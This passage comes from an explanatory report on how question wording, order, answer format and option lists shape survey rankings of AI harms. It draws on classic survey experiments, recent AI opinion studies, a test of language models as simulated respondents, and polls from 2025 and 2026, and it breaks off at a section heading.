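These answers can all be accurate, since a person can think that the economy is the country's biggest problem today and that global warming is the biggest threat to the world's future. But a newspaper could report either result as what Americans care about most. Many of the harms people fear from AI are in the future and would cross borders, so people will tend not to mention them when asked about the country's problems today. The Argument's question about voters' top issues, for example, is closer to the question in the first row of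 the table than to the one in the last.

Two studies by Geer offer evidence against the common objection that open questions measure how articulate people are. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988) found that almost everyone answered such questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions. A later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), concluded that the answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

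A less visible problem is that the coders' categories can hide new worries. According to *Most Important Problem 1974*, part of the codebook of the American National Election Studies, staff reviewed the categories for this question in 1988 and deleted all those with a history of "too few mentions". That makes the data tidier, but new worries also start with few mentions. If coders have no category for loss of control over AI, they may file it under technology in general, and the results won't show that respondents raised it.

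But Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that properly constructed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones. That supports writing the list of options from open answers, though the job experiments suggest that even a list written this way will change the results.

### How earlier questions change later answers

By 1982 there had been nearly 50 studies of question order, but Smith complained in *Conditional Order Effects* (1982) that they had produced many examples and little understanding. Kalton and Schuman report that many experiments found no effect, even for questions on closely related subjects. The effects that do appear can go in opposite directions.

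Part-whole effects arise when one question covers part of another's subject. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, people reported greater general happiness if they had just answered a question about their marriage. Most married people rate their marriage as very happy, and the earlier question seems to have made them give it more weight in judging their overall happiness. Smith found that the increase was largely confined to people with very happy marriages.

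In an experiment on abortion, the earlier question had the opposite effect. Fewer people approved of abortion for a woman who wants no more children if they had first answered a question about abortion in cases of birth defects. Schuman and Presser thought that people who had already answered about birth defects left that popular reason out when they considered the more general question. Smith pointed out that this doesn't explain why people who opposed abortion even for birth defects also became less likely to approve of the general case, since they had no approval to leave out. He suggested that a contrast effect might be responsible, with not wanting another child looking like a weaker reason next to a serious medical one.

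In both the abortion experiment and a similar one on driving standards, question order changed answers to the general question but not to the specific one. If a question about AI-related job loss comes before one about AI in general, the order is therefore more likely to affect answers to the general question. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because respondents may extend their fear of unemployment to AI as a whole, or they may leave jobs out because they have already covered them.

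Consistency effects come from a wish to treat similar cases alike. In a 1982 experiment, 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured a year of compulsory national service for young men when that question came first, but only 33.1% did when it followed the same question about women. The drop occurred entirely or mainly among people who opposed service for women, depending on how Smith grouped the answers. After rejecting service for women, they apparently felt less able to support it for men.

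The overall change in answers can understate how many people an earlier question influenced, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. Asking first about feeling powerless or ignored reduced confidence in big companies overall, but raised it among the least alienated respondents.

Smith also writes that when people rate many items on the same scale, an item tends to get its highest or lowest average score if it comes first, before respondents have anything to compare it with. A pollster who always starts with deepfakes will therefore treat them differently from every other harm on the list.

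### Early and late options

The order of options within a question also matters, especially in a long list. In 1984, General Social Survey interviewers showed people a card listing thirteen qualities and asked them to choose the three most desirable in a child. Of the respondents with complete answers, 905 saw the standard order and 446 saw the reverse. The table gives the percentage who chose each quality, with its rank in brackets.

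| Quality | Place on standard card | Standard order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1st | 26.4 (5th) | 10.1 (11th) |
| Honest | 3rd | 65.7 (1st) | 48.4 (1st) |
| Considerate of others | 11th | 24.9 (6th) | 39.5 (3rd) |
| Good student | 13th | 6.5 (12th) | 16.4 (7th) |

Honesty lost 17 points when it moved from near the top of the card to near the bottom, but it was popular enough to stay first. Lower in the ranking, reversing the card changed which quality came out ahead. Good manners led consideration by 1.5 points on the standard card but trailed it by 29.4 points on the reversed one. People who got the standard card had more education, so the assignment was not perfectly random. Given how education was related to the answers, this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. The effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

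Satisficing would explain the pattern. A reader who wants to finish quickly can choose the first few acceptable options, and nearly all of these qualities are acceptable. *Measurement*, a National Academies chapter on self-reports, adds that people think about written options in the order they read them. An option that prompts a supporting thought is therefore more likely to be chosen if it comes early, before the reader has other options to think about.

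When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before. A pause follows the last option, so listeners think about it most and remember it most easily. The theory therefore predicts that respondents are more likely to choose an option if it comes early in a written list or late in a spoken one.

The evidence for spoken lists is much weaker. Kalton and colleagues varied the order of spoken options in four simple questions and found, if anything, a gain of about two points for the option read first. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) describe the field as full of apparently inconsistent findings.

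Randomizing the order of options for each respondent prevents any one option from always having the best place. If equal numbers had seen each version of the card, consideration would have averaged 32% and good manners 18%. But the order would still have distorted individual answers, adding noise that makes real differences between qualities harder to see.

### Rating, ranking and agreeing

Ratings can leave two concerns nearly tied, as in the AP-NORC poll on AI, and researchers have long debated whether rankings are better. Alwin and Krosnick compared the two formats in *The measurement of values in surveys*, using the same thirteen qualities for both. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a random third of respondents rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important", while the rest picked the three most and three least desirable.

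The overall order was almost the same. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a longer report on the experiment, gives a correlation of 0.966 between the two orders among parents, where 1 would mean identical orders. In both, honesty came first and the last item was acting as a boy or girl should.

The formats differed much more in their results for individual parents. In the rankings, parents who valued obedience and good manners tended to give less weight to judgment and curiosity. In the ratings, parents who scored obedience and good manners highly tended to score judgment and curiosity highly too. Education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in how parents weighed obedience against independence when this was measured by rankings, but only 27% when it was measured by ratings. A pollster may therefore get much the same national order of AI harms from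 either format, but different answers about whether graduates and non-graduates have different priorities.

The report favours rankings, but the ranking format itself creates some of the opposition between values that they show, because a parent who moves obedience up the list must move something else down. In *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) presented evidence that ratings are more valid than rankings.

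Careless answers are one reason to distrust ratings. Krosnick and Alwin found that almost 10% of raters gave all thirteen qualities the same score, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less education did this more often. Some of these answers may have been sincere, because a person can believe that honesty, responsibility and self-control are all extremely important. But when they removed the respondents who had distinguished least between the qualities, the patterns in the ratings looked more like those in the rankings.

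Someone who rates every harm a 5 narrows the gaps between the average ratings but leaves their order unchanged. A careless person who has to pick three items from a list may take the first three that seem reasonable, which does change the order. This may help explain why the ratings and rankings agreed so well on the overall order despite the careless ratings.

The number of answers people may give affects some surveys more than others. Yeager and colleagues found nearly identical results whether they counted only the first problem each person mentioned or all of them. In the example of the 55 ballots, however, allowing three choices instead of two moved loss of skills from last place to first. When people may tick every option that applies, they can satisfice by stopping after a few. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each harm makes them consider the whole list, but also makes it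 easy to say yes to everything.

This tendency to say yes or agree can be strong. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% did. Another group was asked about the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame. If people had answered only according to their views, about 59.6% would have disagreed, but 43.2% did. Depending on the wording used, a newspaper could have reported that most Americans blame individuals or that most don't disagree with blaming social conditions.

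Agreement bias may not affect how items rank when they all have the same form. It distorts the results more when a pollster compares a statement that AI is dangerous with a statement that AI is safe, or when a single statement contains the comparison, as in "AI escaping control is a greater threat than AI taking jobs".

### Why deaths don't predict priorities

These experiments show that the method affects rankings, but not what people are thinking about when they set priorities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied this directly. Many scholars had argued that Americans want the government to spend heavily on rare dangers such as terrorism because they misjudge how common those dangers are. Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* tested that idea with an online survey of 3,000 American adults, covering 100 life-threatening risks.

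Each respondent made 60 comparisons, each between two randomly chosen risks. The survey covered nine dimensions, including which risk killed more Americans last year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, and which it should spend more on. A risk's score was the share of comparisons it won. Friedman preferred this method to ratings because respondents could not call everything a top priority and people who use a rating scale differently still give comparable answers.

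Respondents knew a lot about the risks. They chose the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But they didn't want spending to match the number of deaths. Terrorism ranked 51st for deaths but third for spending, while smoking ranked first for deaths but 45th for spending. Respondents also ranked terrorism second both for unfairness to its victims and for the government's responsibility to act.

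Friedman then used several of the scores together to predict spending priorities. With the other scores held constant, a risk chosen ten percentage points more often in comparisons on fairness was chosen about 4.1 points more often in comparisons on spending. The increase was 3.4 points for government responsibility and only 1.1 for harm. The pattern held for Republicans and Democrats and across education levels, even though the groups disagreed about particular risks. Climate change, for example, ranked sixth among Democrats' spending priorities and 69th among Republicans'.

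The study is correlational, so it doesn't prove that moral judgments cause priorities. People might first decide which risks they want funded, then call those risks unfair or the government's job. The questions about government responsibility and government spending are also similar, though Friedman points out that their answers can differ, since nuclear war ranked first for responsibility and 21st for spending. Because the comparisons are relative, the study cannot show whether people overestimate all risks. It does make a purely factual explanation of people's priorities unlikely, so even well-informed respondents may rank AI harms differently by size than by priority for the government.

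Artificial intelligence ranked 88th of the 100 risks for spending, while cyberattacks ranked 17th and biological terrorism 14th. Both of those attacks now appear on lists of AI risks, which illustrates how the same danger can look minor or urgent depending on whether the list names the technology or the attack. The survey dates from the late 2010s, so it is weak evidence of opinion now.

Each risk's score also depended on which other risks were on the list, because a share of wins against random opponents works like a Borda count. Friedman included every cause of death that killed at least 1,000 Americans in a year, so much of the list was diseases. AI would have won more often against a list of other new technologies.

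Friedman also asked both which risk should get more money in total and where an extra $1 billion should go. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, which he took as strong agreement. Yet kidney disease ranked 44th on total spending and 16th on extra spending, while infrastructure collapse fell from 16th to 39th. Some of this is chance, since each score came from only about 400 comparisons and many risks in the middle had similar scores. Still, an agency that could fund only the top 20 would have chosen different risks depending on which question it used.

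### When the effects are large

Effects are most obviously large when people have weak opinions. About 30% of people gave an opinion on bills that hardly anyone could have known about. When Schuman and Presser offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. In other experiments, first asking people whether they had an opinion typically increased "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. The increase was much larger for an unfamiliar topic and much smaller for a very familiar one.

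People without a firm view should also be easier to sway. Smith found that question order most affected people in the middle of the alienation scale, and that it also had a large effect on those in the middle of the government spending scale. He suspected that many of these people had no settled opinion. On spending, 32.8% of the middle group had not voted, compared with 22.3% of all respondents, but he found no such difference on alienation. He called his explanation plausible but unproven. Caring about a subject may not make people harder to sway, since parents in Krosnick and Alwin's study were no better than non-parents at distinguishing between the qualities of a child.

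The length of the list also matters. The two-point effects came from simple questions, while the 17-point effect came from a written list of thirteen qualities, most of which sounded good. Many lists of AI harms are long, contain only items that sound bad, and include terms people may never have heard, so there is reason to expect effects nearer the upper end of this range.

Repeated experiments have confirmed some findings and weakened others. The gap between open and closed questions appeared again in two further tests with an improved list, and changing the wording from today's national problems to the world's future changed answers in three separate samples. But the marriage question raised reported general happiness in the General Social Survey and not in a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser. Offering a middle option changed the balance of opinion in two of three experiments by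 Kalton and colleagues, although Presser and Schuman had earlier found that it drew people from both sides in proportion. An effect measured on one question is therefore a poor guide to how much to correct another, and a pollster who wants to know how far the method moved a particular ranking has to vary the method in that survey.

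## Experiments on how people judge AI risks

Experiments on jobs, crime and the qualities of children can only suggest how the method of asking would affect rankings of AI harms. A few researchers have run experiments about AI itself, varying features such as the answer format, what people read beforehand or which items they compare. Several of these changes clearly affected how worried people said they were. There is much less evidence on whether they change which harm ranks first, partly because most of the studies didn't ask people to rank harms.

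### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found by far the largest effect. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

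The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates to see what the public thought. The graduates first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed people ten examples of odds and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

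| Median estimate | Percentage question | The same as odds | "1 in X" question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The second method lowered the estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. A newspaper could have used the first survey to report that the public roughly agrees with the experts, or the second to report that people think extinction is less likely than a particular baby becoming president.

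The cause is unclear because the institute added examples and changed the answer format at the same time. The examples may have lowered the answers, since people who have just read about lightning and presidents may choose a number in that range. The format may also have had an effect. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because people rarely use smaller percentages, whereas odds of one in millions are familiar from lotteries. The same sample answered both versions at different times, so the comparison wasn't a split-ballot experiment.

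A reader commenting on the announcement proposed a test to separate the two explanations. One version would keep percentages but give rare examples, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would keep odds but give only common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The institute's follow-up included neither version. An employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff and that a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way.

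The employee also thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, since most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the "1 in X" question lowered the experts' 3% median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of only 1,000, the median would become about 1 in 33,000.

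The results provide little evidence about how people rank harms. Extinction caused by AI must be less likely than extinction from any cause, so the two estimates could not sensibly have switched order. The estimate for AI was 40% of the total in the first survey and 50% in the second, which suggests that the method can change the estimates enormously while hardly affecting their relative sizes. A proper test would have people estimate the odds of extinction from AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately.

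### Reading about catastrophe

Some people argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

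Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People remained much more worried about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, so the order of the two concerns didn't change.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people stop worrying about bias once they hear about extinction. But the argument is often about attention and political effort, which are limited. Ratings have no such limit, so people can rate one harm as more concerning without rating another as less so.

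Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate an immediate harm at 9 out of 10 and extinction at 3, while the other 40 rate them at 7 and 6. Frightening headlines then add two points to everyone's rating of extinction. The average rating stays at 8.2 for the immediate harm and rises from 4.2 to 6.2 for extinction, which is the pattern Hoes and Gilardi found. But if a pollster asked which of the two worried people more, the share choosing extinction would rise from 0% to 40%, and the share choosing the immediate harm would fall from 100% to 60%, although nobody had become less worried about it. A forced-choice version of the experiment could therefore show a distraction effect that does not appear in ratings.

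Other critics object to writing about AI as if it were human, because they think it gives people a false idea of what the technology can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language affects opinion in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online and gave each of them seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Half of the packets used human-like language, such as references to how models "think", and the others had the same content in plainer words. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and 718 passed a reading test and stayed in this part of the study.

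The choice of language made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control over AI and expectations about AI replacing doctors and teachers. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Small effects could still build up over years of reading such language.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. The researchers included it to check whether a single reading session could change people's answers. Afterwards, this group took a more negative view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for the impact on society and 37 for safety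 testing. The evidence was inconclusive for loss of control and favoured little or no change for AI replacing human workers.

The finding about society is more convincing than the one about safety testing, because the survey had only one question about society but used different sets of questions about safety testing before and after the reading. Some of the change in answers about safety testing may therefore come from the questions. The comparison between human-like and plain language doesn't have this problem, because everyone answered the same two questionnaires. The Doomsday analysis also compared the group's answers only with its own earlier ones, so it doesn't show how much they would have changed after reading something else.

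Oddly, a packet about catastrophe changed people's overall view of AI but had no clear effect on their fear of losing control of it. One possible explanation is that general judgments shift more easily than specific ones, as in the question-order experiments on abortion and driving. If so, alarming news could make AI less popular without making people rank loss of control higher among its harms. But 97 people are too few to establish this, and nobody in the study ranked harms.

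### Choosing between messages and between policies

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had people choose between AI harms, presented as campaign messages. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

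Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

Worries about relationships, jobs and losing control of AI come out almost level when people rate them, whereas in the message test jobs came first and existential risk last. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The paper also cites polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. A difference like this is expected when people have to choose, but the samples, countries and questions also differed, so the format may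 not be the cause.

A message can also do badly for reasons other than lack of concern. Someone terrified of extinction may think a petition is useless against it. The same may be true of messages about jobs. Participants in the paper's focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a harm. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, did so badly that it significantly lowered the theme's average. People picked the other two as best about as often as worst. The authors come from campaigning and policy organisations, and other writers might have found a more persuasive way to talk about extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential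 risk, although such weapons could also kill vast numbers of people.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared forced choice and ratings directly by asking the same people for both. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal combined three features:

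- **Aim:** strengthening people's safety or strengthening innovation.
- **Regulator:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

A computer combined the features at random, which let the researchers estimate each feature's effect separately. This is called a conjoint experiment. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

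People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. The ratings showed the same preferences, but even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of 4. As in the survey on the qualities of a child, the format hardly affected the overall order. A government could still draw different conclusions from the two formats. The ratings suggest that the public would accept regulation aimed at innovation, while the choices suggest that it would prefer regulation aimed at safety.

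The size of the gap also depends on which pairs are counted. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could not reveal a preference between safety and innovation. The 12-point figure includes those pairs, which pulls it towards zero. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60.5% of the time and innovation about 39.5%, a gap of 21 points.

The subject of the proposals affected the results more than the answer format did. Respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between them for the workplace. A single question about regulating "AI" would have hidden that difference. But the study is only indirect evidence about harms, because "safety against AI harms" could mean protection against anything from fraud to extinction.

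### Thirteen challenges, five at a time

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans that included 13 "governance challenges", such as preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy. Zhang, in *How social science research can inform AI governance*, explains that each respondent saw five of these, chosen at random, so about 770 people judged each challenge. Respondents estimated how likely each one was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it carefully.

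The table gives the results for six of the challenges, with ranks out of 13 in brackets. The Center for the Governance of AI published the data. On the importance scale, 2 means "somewhat important" and 3 means "very important".

| Challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 66.9% (3rd) | 68.6% (4th) | 2.62 (1st) |
| Cyberattacks | 66.2% (4th) | 69.4% (3rd) | 2.59 (2nd) |
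| Autonomous weapons | 54.7% (13th) | 62.3% (joint 9th) | 2.58 (3rd) |
| Surveillance | 69.0% (1st) | 71.2% (joint 1st) | 2.56 (joint 4th) |
| Job losses | 62.3% (5th) | 64.6% (5th) | 2.50 (12th) |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55.2% (12th) | 58.3% (12th) | 2.47 (13th) |

In the United States, autonomous weapons ranked last for likelihood but third for importance, while job losses fell from fifth for likelihood to twelfth for importance. The example of Dana, the invented bookkeeper, illustrated the same difference between likelihood and priority.

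The importance ranking is less precise than it looks, because all 13 averages fall between 2.47 and 2.62. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, each average would have a sampling margin of error of about 0.05 points. Most adjacent ranks would then be statistically tied, and even third and twelfth place would be barely distinguishable.

The survey's summary, also published by the Center for the Governance of AI, lists surveillance first, followed by fake and harmful content, cyberattacks and data privacy. Multiplying each challenge's worldwide likelihood by its importance gives the same order. The importance ratings hardly varied, so likelihood largely decided the order, and data privacy came fourth despite having the highest importance rating.

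Showing each person a random subset of harms gives them fewer items to judge and varies which harms appear together. It also creates an experiment within the survey. Anyone who saw the item on job losses had a one in three chance of also seeing the one on autonomous weapons. A researcher could therefore compare the job-loss ratings of the about 260 people who saw both items with those of the about 510 who saw the first but not the second. If the ratings differed, that would show that the rest of the list affects how people judge a harm.

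Like Friedman's survey, another part of this one suggests that answers depend on whether a list names AI as a whole or a particular harm. Respondents estimated the likelihood of five global risks drawn from a list of 15. "Harmful consequences of AI" averaged 45%, tied for last with synthetic biology, while cyberattacks averaged 68%. Yet each of the 13 AI challenges averaged at least 58% for the world. These averages would contradict each other if the questions had defined harm the same way, because harm from one use of AI is also harm from AI.

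However, the definitions differed. The questionnaire published by the Center for the Governance of AI defines a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least one in ten people worldwide, while the challenges only had to affect "large numbers of people". People may also find a specific harm easier to imagine than AI in general. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

Zhang and Dafoe also randomized the wording of some questions. Respondents judged whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management, and the term made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether a question about AI creating or destroying jobs referred to the next 10, 20 or 50 years or gave no date. Yeager and colleagues found a large effect when they changed the time and place in their question, but unlike the jobs question, theirs let respondents name any problem, so a new time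 frame could bring different problems to mind.

### Questions that surveys rarely test

Most surveys that track opinion on AI use one version of each question, partly because they are meant to measure change over time. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this. They ran the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey in 2021 and twice in 2023, with 3,500 American adults in total, and write in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that they did not systematically vary the framing of questions because the survey would have become too long.

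A six-month pause in some AI development had the support of 69.1% of respondents when the question presented the case for it, and 65.9% when the question gave the critics' view instead. Public support for a pause therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which side's argument people have just read.

Adding one word had a much larger effect on statements about how people should treat AI systems. One survey in 2023 asked about "robots/AIs" and another asked about "sentient robots/AIs", meaning those able to have good and bad experiences. The word "sentient" raised agreement by between 2.8 and 18.9 points, depending on the statement. It also moved support for campaigns against the exploitation of AIs from third to fifth most popular of ten statements. People may have been consistent, since a sentient machine differs from an ordinary one. The surveys also used separate samples a few weeks apart,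 rather than random halves of one sample.

The two 2023 surveys also provided an unplanned test of how context affects answers. Both asked whether people supported the same three bans, but the later survey had more questions about risks to humans.

| Proposed ban | Support in April–May | Support in May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
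| Sentient AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |

Support for all three bans was higher in the second survey, and the eight-point increase for the ban on sentient AI is about twice the margin of sampling error for a comparison of this size. Anthis and colleagues mention the other questions, the later date and chance as possible explanations. The bans ranked in the same order in both surveys, although the gap between first and last place shrank from 6.3 points to 2.8.

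Many researchers also skip simpler checks. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. Such feedback can reveal that people misunderstand a question or that a list leaves out something they care about, but it can't measure how much a different order or list would change the results.

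None of these studies randomly split a sample in half, gave each half the same AI harms in a different fixed order or a different set of options, and compared the resulting rankings. Several did randomise the order of their questions, but researchers can measure the effect of order only if they compare people who saw an item early with people who saw it late. Hou and colleagues kept the order fixed within three of their five groups of questions, and they recommend that future studies vary it. For lists of AI harms, the size of order and option-set effects must therefore still be inferred from research on other topics.

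### Simulated respondents

Testing many versions of a questionnaire on people is expensive, so some researchers ask language models to answer as if they were members of the public. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested this approach by giving two models about 8,000 fictional profiles each, with details such as age, occupation and hobbies. They compared the models' answers with a large Korean survey on media and AI use. On average, the models' estimates were wrong by 14 to 19 percentage points.

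Question order also affected the models' answers. For 1,141 of the profiles, Kim and Cho had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer the same questionnaire several times in the standard order and once with the 36 questions shuffled separately for each profile. Shuffling significantly changed the results for five of the eight services. The estimated use of short videos rose from 33.4% to 60.1%, whereas repeating the standard order changed none of the eight figures by more than 2.8 points.

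| Service | Standard order | Shuffled order | Survey of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 33.4% (7th) | 60.1% (4th) | 69.8% (4th) |
| Social networks | 49.5% (4th) | 53.2% (5th) | 61.4% (5th) |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% (6th) | 49.8% (6th) | 22.9% (6th) |
| Generative AI | 41.1% (5th) | 46.9% (7th) | 13.8% (7th) |

Shuffling the questions put all eight services in the same order as the real survey, even though many of the percentages were still badly wrong. The estimate for generative AI became less accurate as its rank became correct. This shows that a ranking can be right when the percentages behind it are wrong, but one run with shuffled questions isn't enough to show that it would happen again.

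Wording also affected the estimates. The original question described short videos as a type of streaming service. When Kim and Cho replaced that description with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, Gemini's estimate rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. The estimate from the other model, EXAONE, rose from 52.9% to 81.3%, though that figure is less certain because more of its answers were unusable.

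A pollster could use simulated respondents to find questions that look sensitive to order or wording, but would still need to test those questions on people. Kim and Cho did not give real people the reworded or shuffled questions, so their results don't show whether Koreans would have reacted as the models did. Their questions were also about which services people use, and a model's answers about AI harms might be more or less stable.

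## Polls of 2025 and 2026 compared

None of the experiments described so far gave random halves of a sample different lists of AI harms. The closest substitute is to compare polls that different organisations published at about the same time. Six American surveys came out within five weeks in September and October 2026.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. Two more polls followed within days, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for The Economist. Quinnipiac published its poll on September 30, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported AP-NORC's on October 8.

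Chapman University in California released its yearly survey of American fears on October 20. *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* (Ayhan, 2026) lists the ten most common. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), so they are about half a year older than those in the other polls.

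| Poll | People | Question, in brief | Answer format | AI harm in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, Sept 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | Scale including "moderate", "significant" and "almost certain" | None, as it covers one harm |
| CBS News, published Sept 18 | Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Separate answer for each worry | Not this one, as another worry was more common |
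| Economist/YouGov, Sept 18–21 | Americans | How serious are the risks of AI? | Scale including "very serious" | None, as it covers AI as a whole |
| Quinnipiac, published Sept 30 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Four levels of concern | None, as it covers one harm |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Adults | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | Choice of two | Humans using AI |
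| AP-NORC, published Oct 8 | Adults | How important is each of these aims for the government's handling of AI? | Importance scale for each aim | Near tie between human control and protecting workers |
| Chapman, spring 2026 | Americans | How afraid are you of each of these things? | Level of fear for each item | AI harming the political process |

Three of the seven questions don't rank AI harms. The best-known figures from Politico and Quinnipiac are both about extinction and don't compare it with any other harm, but someone who read the headlines could take them to mean that extinction had become the public's main worry about AI.

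Even those two figures are hard to compare. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%, ten points below Quinnipiac's 73%. But the results are nearly the same if only the stronger answers count, with 37% in Politico's top two categories and 38% "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll. The gap comes almost entirely from the middle answers, "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned", which don't mean the same thing.

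### Human survival and human misuse

Comparing two results within the Quinnipiac poll gives better evidence about method than any comparison between polls. The poll found 73% concerned about survival, and a 52% to 33% split between human misuse and AI agents. Because both results come from the same sample, differences in pollster, date, sample or recent news cannot explain why AI itself looks like a majority concern in one and a minority concern in the other.

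The two questions differed in subject as well as format. One was about threats to human survival from future systems, while the other was about harm to humanity, which could include large-scale fraud or a rigged election. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is the likely cause of extinction, and criminals the likely cause of lesser harms, would have good reason to answer both questions as the majority did.

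People who weren't worried also answered the forced-choice question. A quarter of the sample was "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all" about survival, but only 2% volunteered that neither humans nor AI agents would harm humanity, and another 12% gave no opinion. So at least a tenth of the sample was unconcerned about survival and still picked a side. Some of these people may have chosen "more concerned about AI agents" because they were mildly worried about AI agents and even less worried about humans.

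The published figures also don't show what the most worried people chose. The 38% who were very concerned about survival and the 33% who picked AI agents might be the same people, but the percentages also allow for no overlap at all. The pollster already has the data to check this by cross-tabulating the two answers.

The press release's claim that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse goes beyond these results, since each person who put misuse first may be only slightly more worried about it. Ratings of both dangers on the same scale would help test the claim. It would look right if 95% were concerned about misuse and 73% about survival, but if the two ratings were nearly equal, the 52% would mostly be people who had only a slight preference when they had to choose.

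### Workers and human control

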